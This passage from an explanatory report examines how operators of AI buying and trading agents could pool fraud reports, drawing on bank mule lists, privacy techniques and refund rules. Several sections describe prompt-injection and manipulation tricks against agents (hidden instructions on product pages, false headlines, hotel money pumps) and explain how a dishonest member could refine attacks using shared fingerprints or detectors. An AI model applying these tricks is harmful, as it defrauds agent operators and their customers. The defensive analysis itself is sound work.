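Gatta and colleagues also compare two punishments for theft. The seller either has to start again under a new name or keeps its old name with a lower rating. If a single bad report counts for a tenth of the average, a theft reduces a perfect rating from 1 to 0.9, and the seller's business falls by only about 5%. It would steal $700 and still handle $949 the next week. In their numerical solution of the full model, a forced restart generally made theft worthwhile in fewer situations. This is an argument for a consortium to list a proven thief outright instead of averaging one bad rating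 with hundreds of good ones.

A seller that has to lock up money in a deposit earns less from each sale, so it has less reason to invest in its reputation, and in the model it provides lower quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft, and note that a deposit costs the seller less if it earns interest.

The model is not based on data, and it assumes that a theft always has consequences. A hotel dealer who takes $3 from an agent may keep his deposit because nobody notices. Real sellers may also calculate less carefully than the model assumes. Still, the main lesson seems robust, because it depends only on how the value of a name compares with the value of the money that passes through it.

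### A registry of agents

The best-known attempt to give agents lasting names is ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025. It has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a digital token and records which blockchain address controls it. The Reputation Registry lets clients attach feedback, and each marketplace decides how to combine it into a score. The Validation Registry holds other evidence, such as proof that an agent ran on particular hardware.

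Gatta and colleagues point out that the standard identifies the agent, but not necessarily the person or firm behind it. Anybody can register another agent. Owners can also normally transfer the token, so a cheat could buy an agent with a good record, much as scammers buy aged bank accounts.

So far, few people leave ratings. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of fewer than 4,000 in total, and an estimate that manipulating a typical score costs less than a third of a cent.

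*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a different system in which agents rate the websites, tools and other agents they use. Cairn simplifies web addresses before matching them, so two versions of the same address count as one service. This solves a common problem with shared lists, where one member's warning doesn't help another who writes the name slightly differently.

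Cairn also limits the effect of a single report. An unrated service starts at 0.5, and one report of the worst kind lowers its score only to 0.458. Reports lose half their weight every three days, so less than 1% remains after three weeks, compared with the five or six years of the bank and merchant lists. A cheat could therefore wait for bad reports to fade, but a mistaken report does an honest service little lasting harm.

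Chard and colleagues tested the system in simulations with dishonest raters. It worked well while they were a minority, but as their share approached half, nearly every honest agent looked dishonest. Names cost two cents each, so a cheat could afford enough of them to form a majority unless the system limited who may rate.

The simulations also showed a problem with strict blacklists. When agents chose partners at random, the system identified persistent liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed liars and false alarms, of 1.00. When agents refused to deal with anyone rated below a threshold, the score fell to 0.07 because they stopped collecting new evidence about the agents they avoided. Letting agents occasionally deal with low-rated partners, in proportion to their ratings, brought it back to 0.94. A consortium could get the same benefit by occasionally making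 very small test purchases from listed sellers.

### Ratings that cost real money to fake

In a study at Circle, Ramji and colleagues tried to judge sellers by who pays them, without using ratings. They collected data on 66 million x402 payments from March to August 2026, which totaled $6.1 million and had a median of one cent.

The Anduin system starts from sellers that a buyer already uses. Suppose Maria's agent regularly pays a weather service. If another buyer pays both that weather service and a map service, Maria's agent has some reason to trust the map service. The more the two buyers have spent along this chain of payments, the better the map service's rating.

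A cheat who wants to promote a fake map service can create 1,000 buyers that pay it, and the money returns to him. But to connect these buyers with Maria's agent, he also has to pay the real weather service, and he doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake seller's rating can't exceed what its fake buyers have spent at honest services, however many buyers the cheat creates.

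They tested this on 813 buyers who later paid a seller that was new to them. The simulated cheat tried to put his own service at the top of all their lists.

| Method | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Share of their $41,331 spending | Share of buyers whose next new seller it ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count buyers with a seller in common | $358 | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Anduin, best version | $8,259 | 20% | 22.8% |

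So Anduin was about as accurate as the ordinary method and 23 times as expensive to fool. But the 20% is an average over everyone, and a sensible cheat would target particular buyers. Ranking first for the largest buyer alone cost $291, which is 2.3% of what that buyer had spent. The cheat would also receive the weather forecasts his fake buyers paid for, so the real cost would be lower if he had a use for them.

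Two other weaknesses matter more for exploitation. The first is that the proof assumes the cheat controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses. A patient cheat could sell Maria's agent one good forecast for a cent and become a known seller. His fake buyers could then pay him instead of an honest service, so faking would cost him only the fees.

Second, a payment shows that a buyer chose a seller, but it doesn't show whether the buyer got a good deal. The hotel dealer's victims don't know they have lost anything, and many would pay him again. In Anduin, each of those payments would count in his favour.

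There may also be too little repeat business. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90 days before the test, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days. Perhaps most tried the technology only once or had moved to new addresses. In either case, a record attached to an old address would be of little use.

### Five things a list can track

A consortium of agent operators has to decide what its entries describe. The obvious choices are the seller's name, its wallet (the blockchain address that receives the money), its legal owner, the path the money takes after payment, and the trick the seller used.

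| Entry describes | What a cheat needs to escape it | Whom it may wrongly catch |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A new name, almost free on an open network | Honest sellers with similar names or one false report |
| Wallet | A new address and about two cents | Other agents that share the wallet |
| Legal owner | A bought or invented identity, at least a few hundred dollars | People whose documents somebody misused |
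| Payment path | A new way to turn the takings into spendable money | Honest users of the same exchange or processor |
| Trick | A new trick that still works | Honest deals that look similar |

Names are useful mainly for recognising good sellers. A shop with thousands of satisfied customers wants to keep its name, so other operators can rely on its good record unless the name has been sold or stolen. A bad record is less useful because the cheat has probably already abandoned the name.

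Wallets are only slightly better. An operator can be certain which wallet it paid, but several agents may share one, as Ramji and colleagues note, so one dishonest agent could ruin the record of the others.

**Legal owners** are the hardest kind of identity to replace, which is why bank and merchant lists use them. They are already available for card payments, since an acquirer has checked every shop that an agent pays by card. On open networks, nobody has to reveal a legal owner. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes environments where several organisations have agreed on common rules from open ones with no central authority. Operators in a consortium can agree on rules for themselves, but they can't impose them on every seller on the internet. They can still tell their own agents to buy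 only from sellers with a checked owner when more than, say, $20 is at stake. This leaves the many one-cent payments uncovered, but little money is lost if one of those goes wrong.

**Payment paths** can link the identities of a cheat with 10,000 names, because he still wants his money in one place. If 10,000 wallets each receive $3 and pass it on to the same address within an hour, the public ledger shows all of the transfers, and an operator can link wallets that have never dealt with the same agent. Funnel accounts at banks follow the same pattern. Eventually, the cheat has to turn his stablecoins into ordinary money, perhaps through an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

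A large exchange may receive money for thousands of honest customers at a single address, so the consortium has to exclude such addresses or it would flag all of those customers. The dealer can also send the money through several more wallets before it reaches an exchange. The FCA found that banks investigated most alerts about the first account to receive stolen money, but often neglected alerts about later ones. Operators would need software that keeps following the money after the first transfer.

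A consortium could store tricks that have worked on somebody's agent, such as hidden instructions, false headlines and deal sequences. The next operator's software would compare each new offer with this collection, and could recognise a trick even from a new seller because the match doesn't depend on the seller's identity. MuleHunter.AI does something similar when it looks for 19 patterns of behaviour instead of known mules.

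How well this works depends on how members describe a trick. If they share only its exact text, a scammer can easily evade detection by rewording it. In Wang and Saxena's test, changing one name in an old hoax was enough to fool Gemini, and software that searched for the original wording would also have missed the new version. The hotel money pump is much harder to disguise. The dealer can change his name, the hotels and the number of steps, but to take the agent's money he has to lead it back to a room it values no more than the one it began with. Software can check for this by comparing what the agent held at the start with what it holds now, as long as the software treats two similar rooms at the Alder as the same.

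Some honest deals will look the same. If Maria's agent buys shoes, returns them because they don't fit and pays a $3 restocking fee, it ends up with no shoes and $3 less than it started with. Without labeling the shop dishonest, the software could pause the deal and check whether anything new had happened between the trades, such as Maria trying on the shoes.

An operator can also test a reported trick on its own agent before a seller tries it, and change the agent's instructions if the trick works. But a dishonest member could use the same report to rob agents outside the consortium.

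The operator could attach all five to one report and let members respond according to how strong the match is. A match with a proven thief's legal owner might be enough to refuse a sale, while a wallet or name match might only trigger a price check. If a new seller with an unknown wallet offered the Cedar for the Alder and $1, then the Birch for the Cedar and $1, the software could stop the agent before the third trade because the trick alone matched the report.

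## Pooling data without handing it over

Members have to share their past reports so that a new offer can be compared with all of them, but those reports contain information they would rather keep private. Banks have the same worry about their customers' accounts. Some are testing private set intersection, which compares two lists, and federated learning, which trains a shared model, because neither requires a bank to hand over its records.

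### Comparing lists of suspects

Suppose Bank A and Bank B each have a list of suspected mule accounts. An account on both lists should probably be frozen, but neither bank wants to show the other its whole list, since some of the suspects will be innocent.

Bank A and Bank B could hash the account numbers, which means replacing each one with a scrambled code that is the same every time, and compare the codes. But a British branch has at most 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers. If both banks use the same method, Bank B could hash them all within minutes and look up Bank A's codes.

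Private set intersection avoids this. *PEPSI* (2023) defines it as a way for two parties to find the overlap between their sets and reveal nothing else. In one common method, both banks scramble each entry, and the result is the same whichever bank goes first. In a toy version, a bank scrambles a number by raising it to a secret power and taking the remainder after dividing by 23. Bank A's secret power is 3 and Bank B's is 5.

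1. Bank A suspects accounts 2, 3 and 13. It scrambles them into 8, 4 and 12 (3³ is 27, for example, which leaves 4) and sends them to Bank B.
2. Bank B scrambles these again with its own power and returns 16, 12 and 18, in the same order.
3. Bank B suspects accounts 3, 9 and 16. It scrambles them into 13, 8 and 6, shuffles them and sends them to Bank A.
4. Bank A scrambles these again and gets 12, 6 and 9.
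5. Only 12 appears in both results. It was second on Bank A's list, so the shared suspect is account 3.

Bank A can't work out Bank B's other suspects without Bank B's secret power. Bank A could try every power with numbers this small, but real systems use numbers too large for that. Bank B hasn't learned which account matched. If it should know too, the banks can repeat the procedure with their roles reversed.

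### What a match gives away

Each bank still learns how long the other's list is. Some versions reveal only how many accounts the banks have in common, but *AnonPSI* (2023) describes how even that count can expose a person. Suppose Bank B submits 100 accounts, including Owen's, and learns that 12 match. It then submits the list again without Owen's account and gets 11, so Owen must be on Bank A's list. If the procedure also reveals the total money attached to the matches, the same subtraction gives Owen's amount.

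*The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) proposes adding dummy entries so that the count is off by a random amount. Like most such protocols, this one assumes that both parties follow the procedure. But a bank can follow every step and still lie about its list. If Bank B submits all 100 million possible account numbers at a branch, it will learn every suspect Bank A has there. Banks therefore need a limit on the length of a list, and probably some way to check what is on it.

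Making these checks faster also reduces privacy somewhat. Comparing one payee with billions of entries is slow, so some systems compare it only with a small "bucket" of similar ones. The party that holds the list then learns which bucket the payee falls into.

### Training one model at many banks

Private set intersection finds only accounts that somebody already suspects, whereas federated learning looks for patterns that could reveal accounts nobody suspects yet. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a version of federated learning for Swift, the cooperative whose messaging network banks use for international payments.

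Suppose the model has one adjustable number, the weight it gives to an account that empties within an hour of receiving money. The weight starts at 1.0.

1. Swift sends a copy of the model to Banks A, B and C.
2. Each bank trains its copy on its own past payments. Bank A has seen many frauds of this kind and raises the weight by 0.6. Bank B raises it by 0.2 and Bank C by 0.1.
3. The banks send these changes, but no transactions, to a central server.
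4. The server averages the changes, which gives 0.3, and sends every bank a model with a weight of 1.3.

The banks repeat this many times, and a real model has many weights. Changes to those weights can reveal information about a bank's customers. For instance, a sudden change in the weight for purchases at garden centres would suggest that the bank's customers had suffered fraud there. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* warns that an attacker might reconstruct the original data from such updates.

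Swift's design therefore includes secure aggregation, which lets the server compute the average without seeing each bank's change. One way is for each pair of banks to agree on a secret number, which one bank adds to its change and the other subtracts from its own. Say that Banks A and B choose 7, A and C choose 2, and B and C choose 4. The server receives 9.6 from Bank A, −2.8 from Bank B and −5.9 from Bank C. These add up to 0.9, so the average is still 0.3, but the server can't work out any bank's change from the number that bank sent.

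With only two banks, secure aggregation wouldn't keep their updates private from each other, because each could subtract its own update from the total to find the other's. Secure aggregation can also hide sabotage, since the server can't easily tell which member sent a harmful update.

A more basic limit of federated learning in fraud detection is that no bank trains on the whole chain of payments. Bank B trains on the £9,000 that arrived and left, while Banks C and D train on the smaller sums they received.

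### What pooling added in the experiments

Swift (2025) tested the idea with 13 financial institutions. The BIS Innovation Hub finished the first phase of Project Aurora in 2023 and later ran Project Hertha.

| Experiment | Members | Data | Baseline | Result with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift's federated learning trial | 13 real institutions | 10 million artificial transactions | A model trained on one institution's data | Twice as effective at finding known frauds |
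| Aurora | 29 simulated institutions in six countries | Two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and firms | Fixed rules at each institution, which found up to 25% of launderers | About 75% of launderers found |
| Hertha | 8 simulated banks | A year of artificial payments, 308 million in all | Banks using machine learning alone, which found 44% of illicit accounts | 49% found |

Much of the gain in Aurora's result, which looks the most impressive, came from replacing rules with machine learning. Institutions that used machine learning on only their own data found roughly half of the launderers, more than twice as many as the rules did. Pooling data raised that share to about 75%.

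The 75% came from a central pool covering all six countries. Each institution encrypted the account identifiers and added random noise to the payment data before sending them in. The researchers wanted to encrypt everything, but the encrypted data was too big to process. The best model found about 80% without any privacy protection, so the protections lowered detection by about five percentage points.

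Aurora also tested a fully federated version in which no transactions left the institutions. It reduced false positives by 40% compared with the rules, while the central pool reduced them by 80%. Institutions working alone with machine learning also achieved about 40%, so federated learning added nothing on that measure. The report is unclear about what share of launderers the federated version found. One passage puts it slightly below 70%, and another says the federated version found twice as many as the rules, which would be about 50%.

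Swift's figure has a fairer baseline, but the announcement omits the underlying rates, so a doubling could mean going from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. It also omits the false positive rate. In a separate trial, institutions checked intelligence about suspicious accounts across borders in real time, but Swift published no measurement of how much that helped.

In Hertha, banks gained most from the payment system operator's risk scores when they fed the scores into their own models and learned which kinds of crime the scores were good at detecting. Simply combining the operator's scores with their own worked much less well. The operator's models also needed labelled examples of past crimes. The BIS Innovation Hub found that without them, the models caught only 6% of illicit accounts instead of 39%, and over nine in ten of their alerts were false.

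All three experiments used artificial transactions. In Aurora, every institution filled in every field in the same format, no laundering scheme lasted more than 14 days, and the labels were correct. Real labels are late and inconsistent, and real criminals, unlike Aurora's simulated ones, change their methods in response to detection. The experiments therefore show that pooling can help when the data is clean, but a bank can't use them to estimate how much money it would save.

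### What uses real data

The BIS Innovation Hub called for real-world trials after Aurora, and in July 2025 its project page still listed them as an aim. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

In Singapore, five banks supply past transactions to a secure environment where researchers train models to find scams, according to *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Collaborates With Banking Industry To Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Mondo Visione's reprint of the central bank's 4 May announcement. The banks hash the account numbers so that only the bank that supplied an account can identify it, and everyone will delete the data when the trial ends.

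The system pools data centrally instead of using federated learning, so the models can look for patterns that cross banks. Hashing hides the account number but leaves the amount and time of each payment visible. Someone inside the environment who knew that a customer had sent $413.27 at 14:02 on a certain day could probably find the record, and perhaps the rest of the account's history. The central bank tries to prevent this by restricting and monitoring access.

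On 18 November, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong presented the pool as the basis for a shared "Scam Detection Utility". The utility would at first cover only accounts and data within Singapore, according to Infobae's *Singapur usará IA para rastrear estafas que pasan por varios bancos* (2026). The central bank will begin designing it in early 2027 (The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*). CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions* reported in July that the trial's findings were due in 2027. So the pool contains real data but isn't yet used to stop payments, and nobody has published the trial's results.

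In Europe, groups of three or four banks planned to start similar trials in 2026 using past customer data, each lasting three to five months, according to Roseman Labs' *Closing the Intelligence Gap*. The trials would use multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result while keeping their own data secret. Roseman Labs, which sells this technology, estimates that the checks could cut losses from push payment fraud by 20–25%.

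The pools that banks use every day, such as the National Fraud Database and the card networks' scores, mostly depend on members trusting whoever runs them.

### What an operator would want to hide

A consortium of agent operators would have to protect more kinds of secrets than a bank does.

| Secret | Who could exploit it | What the operator can share instead | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
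| Trading positions | Traders who bet against the agent | A masked number that counts only towards a total | The total |
| Prompts and logs | Cheats who tailor tricks to them | A fingerprint of the suspicious passage | Roughly what the passage was about |
| Customers and their limits | Sellers, who could raise prices | Nothing, or updates to a shared model | Perhaps some purchases |
| Suspect sellers | The sellers, and rivals who want to know its suppliers | A scrambled list for private set intersection | The length of the list and any matches |
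| The flaw itself | Any cheat | A detector or a remedy | A hint about the flaw |

Totals could be especially useful for trading agents, because the danger of a crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation grew with the number of agents holding the shares. Operators could mask their holdings as banks mask their model updates, and learn, for example, that together they held 120,000 shares without learning who held how many. However, a dishonest member could also use the total to judge when a false headline would be profitable. The consortium might do better to announce only whether the total had passed a danger level.

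Private set intersection works less well for agents than for banks. It finds only exact matches, so it misses a cheat who has changed wallets. Blockchain addresses are also public, so a dishonest member could submit every address on the ledger and learn another operator's entire list of suspects. The technique is better suited to matching the names of legal owners, as long as members can submit only a limited number of names.

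In federated learning, a bank's update summarizes millions of payments, but an update from someone who runs one shopping agent might summarize only 20 purchases, which would be much easier to guess. Secure aggregation among thousands of operators would hide the individual updates, but the operators would still need reliable labels. Hertha's results suggest that the shared model would be nearly useless without them.

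### Reports that teach the trick

If Bank A tells other banks the number of a mule account, a dishonest employee at one of them can do little with it except warn the mule. A report of an exploit is riskier to share because it is close to a set of instructions. Suppose an operator reports the exact hidden passage that made its agent buy overpriced shoes, names the model, and says the trick worked in 28 of 30 replays. Any member could paste the passage into its own product pages and cheat operators outside the consortium, or members that haven't yet acted on the warning.

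A full report is therefore safest when members can fix a flaw faster than a cheat can copy the trick. Members could use software to block a passage within minutes, but a weakness in the model itself might last for months, until its developer trains a new version.

Sharing a fingerprint of the passage instead is one alternative. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, built such a system at Microsoft, whose separate AI services often can't show each other what customers typed, for privacy reasons. When a service detects a prompt injection, it makes the fingerprint in four steps:

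1. It replaces personal details with labels such as "[PERSON]" or "[AMOUNT]".
2. It turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. It reduces each number to one bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. Gill and colleagues do this partly because attackers can sometimes reconstruct the text from a full embedding.
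4. It flips some of the bits at random. The chance of keeping a bit is e^α/(e^α + 1), where a smaller α gives more privacy and a less accurate fingerprint.

Other services fingerprint their own logs in the same way and look for close matches. If α is 2, the system keeps 88% of the bits and flips 12%. Two fingerprints of the same text, each 1,000 bits long, would then differ in about 210 places. Fingerprints of unrelated texts would differ in about 500, if their bits were effectively random. If a cheat rewords the passage so that 100 of the original bits change, the fingerprints would differ in about 270 places, which is still much closer to 210 than to 500.

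In Gill and colleagues' tests, BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older kind of fingerprint. In a larger test, it was 79% accurate at linking related attacks, about 93% as good as the same search without privacy protection. The fingerprint could help with reworded tricks, such as the old hoax that fooled Gemini after one name was changed, but nobody has tested it on agents that buy or trade.

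Unlike Microsoft's services, members of a consortium might try to defraud each other. BinaryShield aims to stop people from recovering the original text, but a dishonest member only needs some text that tricks an agent. He could fingerprint hundreds of his own passages, keep the ones closest to the shared fingerprint, and try them on a rented copy of the model. He could also reword a trick until its fingerprint no longer matched. Members also can't see what text a fingerprint represents, so a dishonest shop could submit the fingerprint of a rival's ordinary product description and make agents avoid it.

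### Sharing the detector

The consortium could instead keep the reports and run the detector itself. Maria's agent would send it the text of a product page and get back a yes or no. The page comes from the seller, so the agent wouldn't have to reveal that Maria will pay $100. A cheat who joined could still test his passages on the detector, but the consortium could limit the number of checks and notice a member that submitted 300 versions of the same paragraph. However, the consortium would see which shops each agent visits.

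Some detectors can be shared while revealing almost nothing about which agents are vulnerable. Software that stops an agent before it pays to return to the hotel room it started with works against any money pump. A cheat who reads the rule learns that money pumps exist, which he could find in a textbook, but not which agents have circular preferences. The consortium could also advise all its members to shuffle offers before their agents read them, without saying which models favor the first one. A seller might guess the reason for the advice, but would gain little from operators who had followed it.

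Hidden instructions are harder to handle this way, because building a good detector requires knowing what they look like. It seems best to let a few analysts see the full passage, since somebody has to check that the report is true. They could pass it to the company behind the model, which can fix the weakness, and let other members use the detector without seeing the passage. Everyone would then have to trust the analysts, much as banks trust the card networks.

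## Who pays for a loss, and why members report it

Privacy techniques make a report safer to share, but a bank still has to file it. When Bank A reports a mule account, its staff spend time on the evidence, and other people may ask why so many of its customers lose money. The banks that then refuse the mule benefit without doing that work or facing those questions. Each bank would therefore do best if all the others reported and it did not, a problem economists call free riding. This may be one reason British firms reported only 37% of the money mules they removed.

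### Two banks that could share

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled this problem with two firms that defend themselves against hackers. The same reasoning works for two banks and a thief, with these assumptions:

- A theft costs a bank a fixed amount. Each extra dollar the bank spends on protection lowers the chance of a theft, but by less than the dollar before.
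- Each bank chooses what portion of its knowledge to share. Sharing is free, and each bank knows the other's portion before it decides how much to spend.
- Each bank minimises the sum of its own spending and its own expected losses. One bank's losses neither help nor harm the other.

In the simplest version, shared knowledge is a perfect substitute for a bank's own spending. Suppose each of two banks would spend $10,000 a month alone, and can share either half of what it learns or nothing. If both share, each spends $6,667 and gets the remaining $3,333 of protection from the other. If Bank A stops sharing, Bank B has to go back to spending $10,000. Bank A still receives half of what Bank B learns, which is now worth $5,000, so it spends only $5,000.

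The table shows how much each bank saves per month compared with working alone.

| | Bank B shares | Bank B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A shares** | A saves $3,333, B saves $3,333 | A saves nothing, B saves $5,000 |
| **Bank A withholds** | A saves $5,000, B saves nothing | Neither saves anything |

If Bank A stops sharing, Bank B has to work harder, and Bank A benefits from the extra work. Bank B can reason the same way, and if both stop sharing, neither saves anything. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms choose freely, the only stable outcome is that nobody shares. In this simple version, sharing is free, so a bank whose partner is silent loses nothing by sharing. If a report costs even $500 in staff time, silence is the better choice whatever the other bank does.

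The model also shows that firms cut their own spending when they receive help, and in some versions they cut it so much that they become less safe. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off overall, because the help saves it more than the extra risk costs.

Gordon and colleagues propose charging each bank for the other's losses, minus a fixed allowance. For example, Bank B's allowance might be $40,000 a year, the amount it would expect to lose if both banks shared information fully and spent the right amount on security. If Bank B actually loses $50,000, Bank A pays $10,000, and if it loses $30,000, Bank A receives $10,000. Bank A then has as much reason to prevent thefts from Bank B as thefts from itself. But the consortium has to verify the losses and estimate the right allowance, and Gordon and colleagues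 warn that badly designed incentives could encourage breaches.

Companies shared little information when they wrote. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an industry sharing centre. The model also leaves out one reason for silence, which is that a bank may win customers when its rival is robbed.

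### How card rules assign the loss

Card networks' rules about who pays for a loss also encourage banks to report fraud, even though the networks don't charge banks for each other's losses. If a thief uses Daniel's card number to buy a $100 coat online, Daniel's bank can pass the loss to the shop through a chargeback. The shop keeps the money only if it can show that the payment was properly authorized and authenticated (Davis Wright Tremaine, *The Next AI Frontier*, 2025). The bank has to file a dispute to get the $100 back, so it has a good reason to report the fraud. It gets nothing for reporting a declined payment, so the networks need a rule that requires those reports.

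The networks have also used liability to spread new equipment. In October 2015, the main American card networks changed who pays when a thief copies a card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card and uses it in a shop. The loss now falls on whichever side failed to support chips, which are much harder to copy.

| | Shop has a chip reader | Shop has no chip reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine card has a chip** | Issuer pays | Acquirer pays, and usually passes the loss to the shop |
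| **Genuine card has no chip** | Issuer pays | Issuer pays |

Shops didn't have to buy chip readers, but those without one began to pay for fraud that a reader would have prevented. The rule is easy to apply because anyone can check whether a shop had a reader.

### Charging the bank that holds the mule account

For years, British bank transfers had no such rule. In the £9,000 "safe account" scam, Bank A can warn its customer before she pays, but only Bank B can close the mule's account or freeze the money in it. Yet Bank B generally lost nothing when the mule got away. Some victims got refunds from their own banks under a voluntary code. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while other firms refunded 17%.

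Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required firms to refund most victims. The sending firm normally pays the customer up to £85,000 per claim within five business days and recovers half from the receiving firm. It may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a customer who was careless, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or disputes with a genuine trader about goods.

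Bank B therefore loses about £4,500 on the £9,000 scam. Suppose it could buy software for £1,000 a month that would stop one such scam every three months, preventing an average of £3,000 in losses a month. Before the rule, Bank B would have saved nothing. Now it would avoid losing £1,500 a month, so the software is worth buying. If the software cost £2,000 a month, it would still prevent more loss than it cost, but Bank B wouldn't buy it. Charging Bank B the whole loss would solve that problem, but Bank A would then have no financial reason to question its customer before she pays.

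There was a lot to gain from putting pressure on receiving firms. In the first half of 2024, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received fraud at 41 times the rate of those groups by value, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR*.

The split also encourages reporting, because Bank A has to tell Bank B about the mule to recover half the refund. This incentive is weaker for small losses. Frontier Economics found a firm that refunded low-value claims without asking the receiving firm for its share. Banks C and D, which received the money from Bank B's mule, owe nothing under the split. Firms also reported fewer measures against these onward transfers than against the first payment.

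### What changed after October 2024

The PSR commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule's first year. The evaluation used data from 23 payment firms, which handle 95% of Faster Payments, along with surveys and interviews. The losses below are from push payment fraud.

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Losses over Faster Payments | 2023 level | About 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
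| Fraudulent payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Losses on payments abroad, outside the rule | £21 million in 2023 | £60 million in 2025 |
| Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges, outside the rule | About £59 million in 2023 | About £153 million in 2025 |

The best evidence that the rule helped comes from the receiving firms. The five with the highest fraud rates before the rule cut those rates by 52–94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%, and some of those five did not improve at all. The PSR calls this a clear sign that the incentives work. The evidence is only suggestive, because firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and some of these firms had weak controls that they would probably have had to fix. Frontier Economics also had no comparison group, since the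 rule applied to every firm at once. The interviews make it more convincing that the incentives played a part. One firm said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and its losses then came in about 50% below forecast.

Crowdfund Insider's *UK APP Reimbursement Rules Help Return Funds to Victims* (2025) quotes critics of the rules who say that criminals remain undeterred, citing a 15% rise in fraud between the first and second quarters of 2025. Some of that rise may be seasonal, since Frontier Economics found that losses peak every summer.

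A harder problem is that the rule may have pushed fraud into payments abroad. The £73 million saving exceeds the £44–56 million a year that firms spend on prevention and administration, and Frontier Economics adds £18 million to the saving for scams that victims hadn't yet reported. But if the rule caused the entire £39 million rise in fraud on payments abroad, the net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics still thinks the effect is probably positive, because fraud would likely have grown without the rule.

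Other critics say the rule makes the wrong firms pay. About 69% of these frauds begin on online platforms, and phone calls and texts account for 31% of the money lost, but neither platforms nor telecoms companies share the cost of refunds. The cost is also uneven among payment firms. At one firm, the extra refunds came to 2.6% of revenue.

There is little sign so far that refunds make customers careless. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Findings on APP Reimbursement Implementation* (2025) reports that the surge in claims some had feared didn't happen. Between October 2024 and March 2026, firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, according to PSR (2026). In Frontier Economics' data, firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as false, although a few firms suspect that more are false. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because only 24% of British consumers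 knew the rule existed in January 2025, whereas a business that runs thousands of agents would read the refund terms carefully and could write them into its software.

The rule also improved data sharing less than one might expect. Firms cooperated more on individual cases but still struggled to exchange data in real time. They told Frontier Economics that pooling is worth little until most firms join, that it costs small firms too much for what they get back, and that efforts to make it compulsory have stalled. Splitting the loss gives Bank A a reason to warn Bank B, but no reason to warn Bank E, where the mule will next apply for an account. The PSR plans to consult on the rule in December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

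### Paying only when at fault

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, assigns losses by fault. It covers phishing in which a thief poses as a real organisation, obtains a customer's login details online and uses them to take the money. It doesn't cover payments that the customer approved, so it wouldn't help the woman who sent £9,000.

Banks and telecoms companies each have a list of duties. For example, banks have to alert customers to outgoing payments in real time, and telecoms companies have to filter out texts with known malicious links. If the bank fails in a duty, it pays the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company didn't, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

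This approach includes the telecoms companies, which Britain's rule leaves out. But a bank that has met every duty has no financial reason to do more, whereas Bank B in Britain saves money whenever it stops a scam. Fault-based rules may also discourage honest reports, because a firm that admits a mistake makes itself liable for the loss. Bank B owes its half whether or not it made a mistake, so it loses nothing by explaining what went wrong.

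### Who pays when an agent is cheated

Nobody has written a complete set of liability rules for AI agents, so the existing ones have to stretch.

| What happens | Who probably pays today |
|---|---|
| A thief steals an agent's card token | The issuer or the shop, as with other card fraud |
| A fake shop takes a card payment and sends nothing | The shop, or its acquirer if the shop has vanished |
| The agent pays $95 for shoes that cost $70 elsewhere | The operator |
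| The agent buys the wrong size | The operator, unless the shop takes the shoes back |
| The agent goes beyond its instructions | Unclear |
| The agent sends stablecoins to a cheat | The operator |

The table leaves out the company that made the language model because it usually has no role in the card payment, and its terms of service normally limit what it owes customers. If a weakness in a model costs 10,000 operators $3 each, the company that could fix the weakness loses nothing directly, much like Bank B before the British rule.

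When an AI agent places an order, it can be unclear who pays for a loss, because that depends on whether the customer authorized the payment. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how a shop could prove authorization, and expects shops to block agents until there is an accepted form of proof. American law usually caps a consumer's liability for unauthorized electronic transfers. But Evotek's *Navigating Agentic Commerce* notes an exception for customers who gave access to another "person" who then exceeded their authority, and it's unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), published on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, adds that payment law has fixed requirements, while an agent may respond differently to the same instruction each time.

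Better records would provide better evidence, but they don't settle who should pay for a loss. AP2, the protocol Google developed, aims to supply proof of what each side intended and leaves the liability principles to the payment networks.

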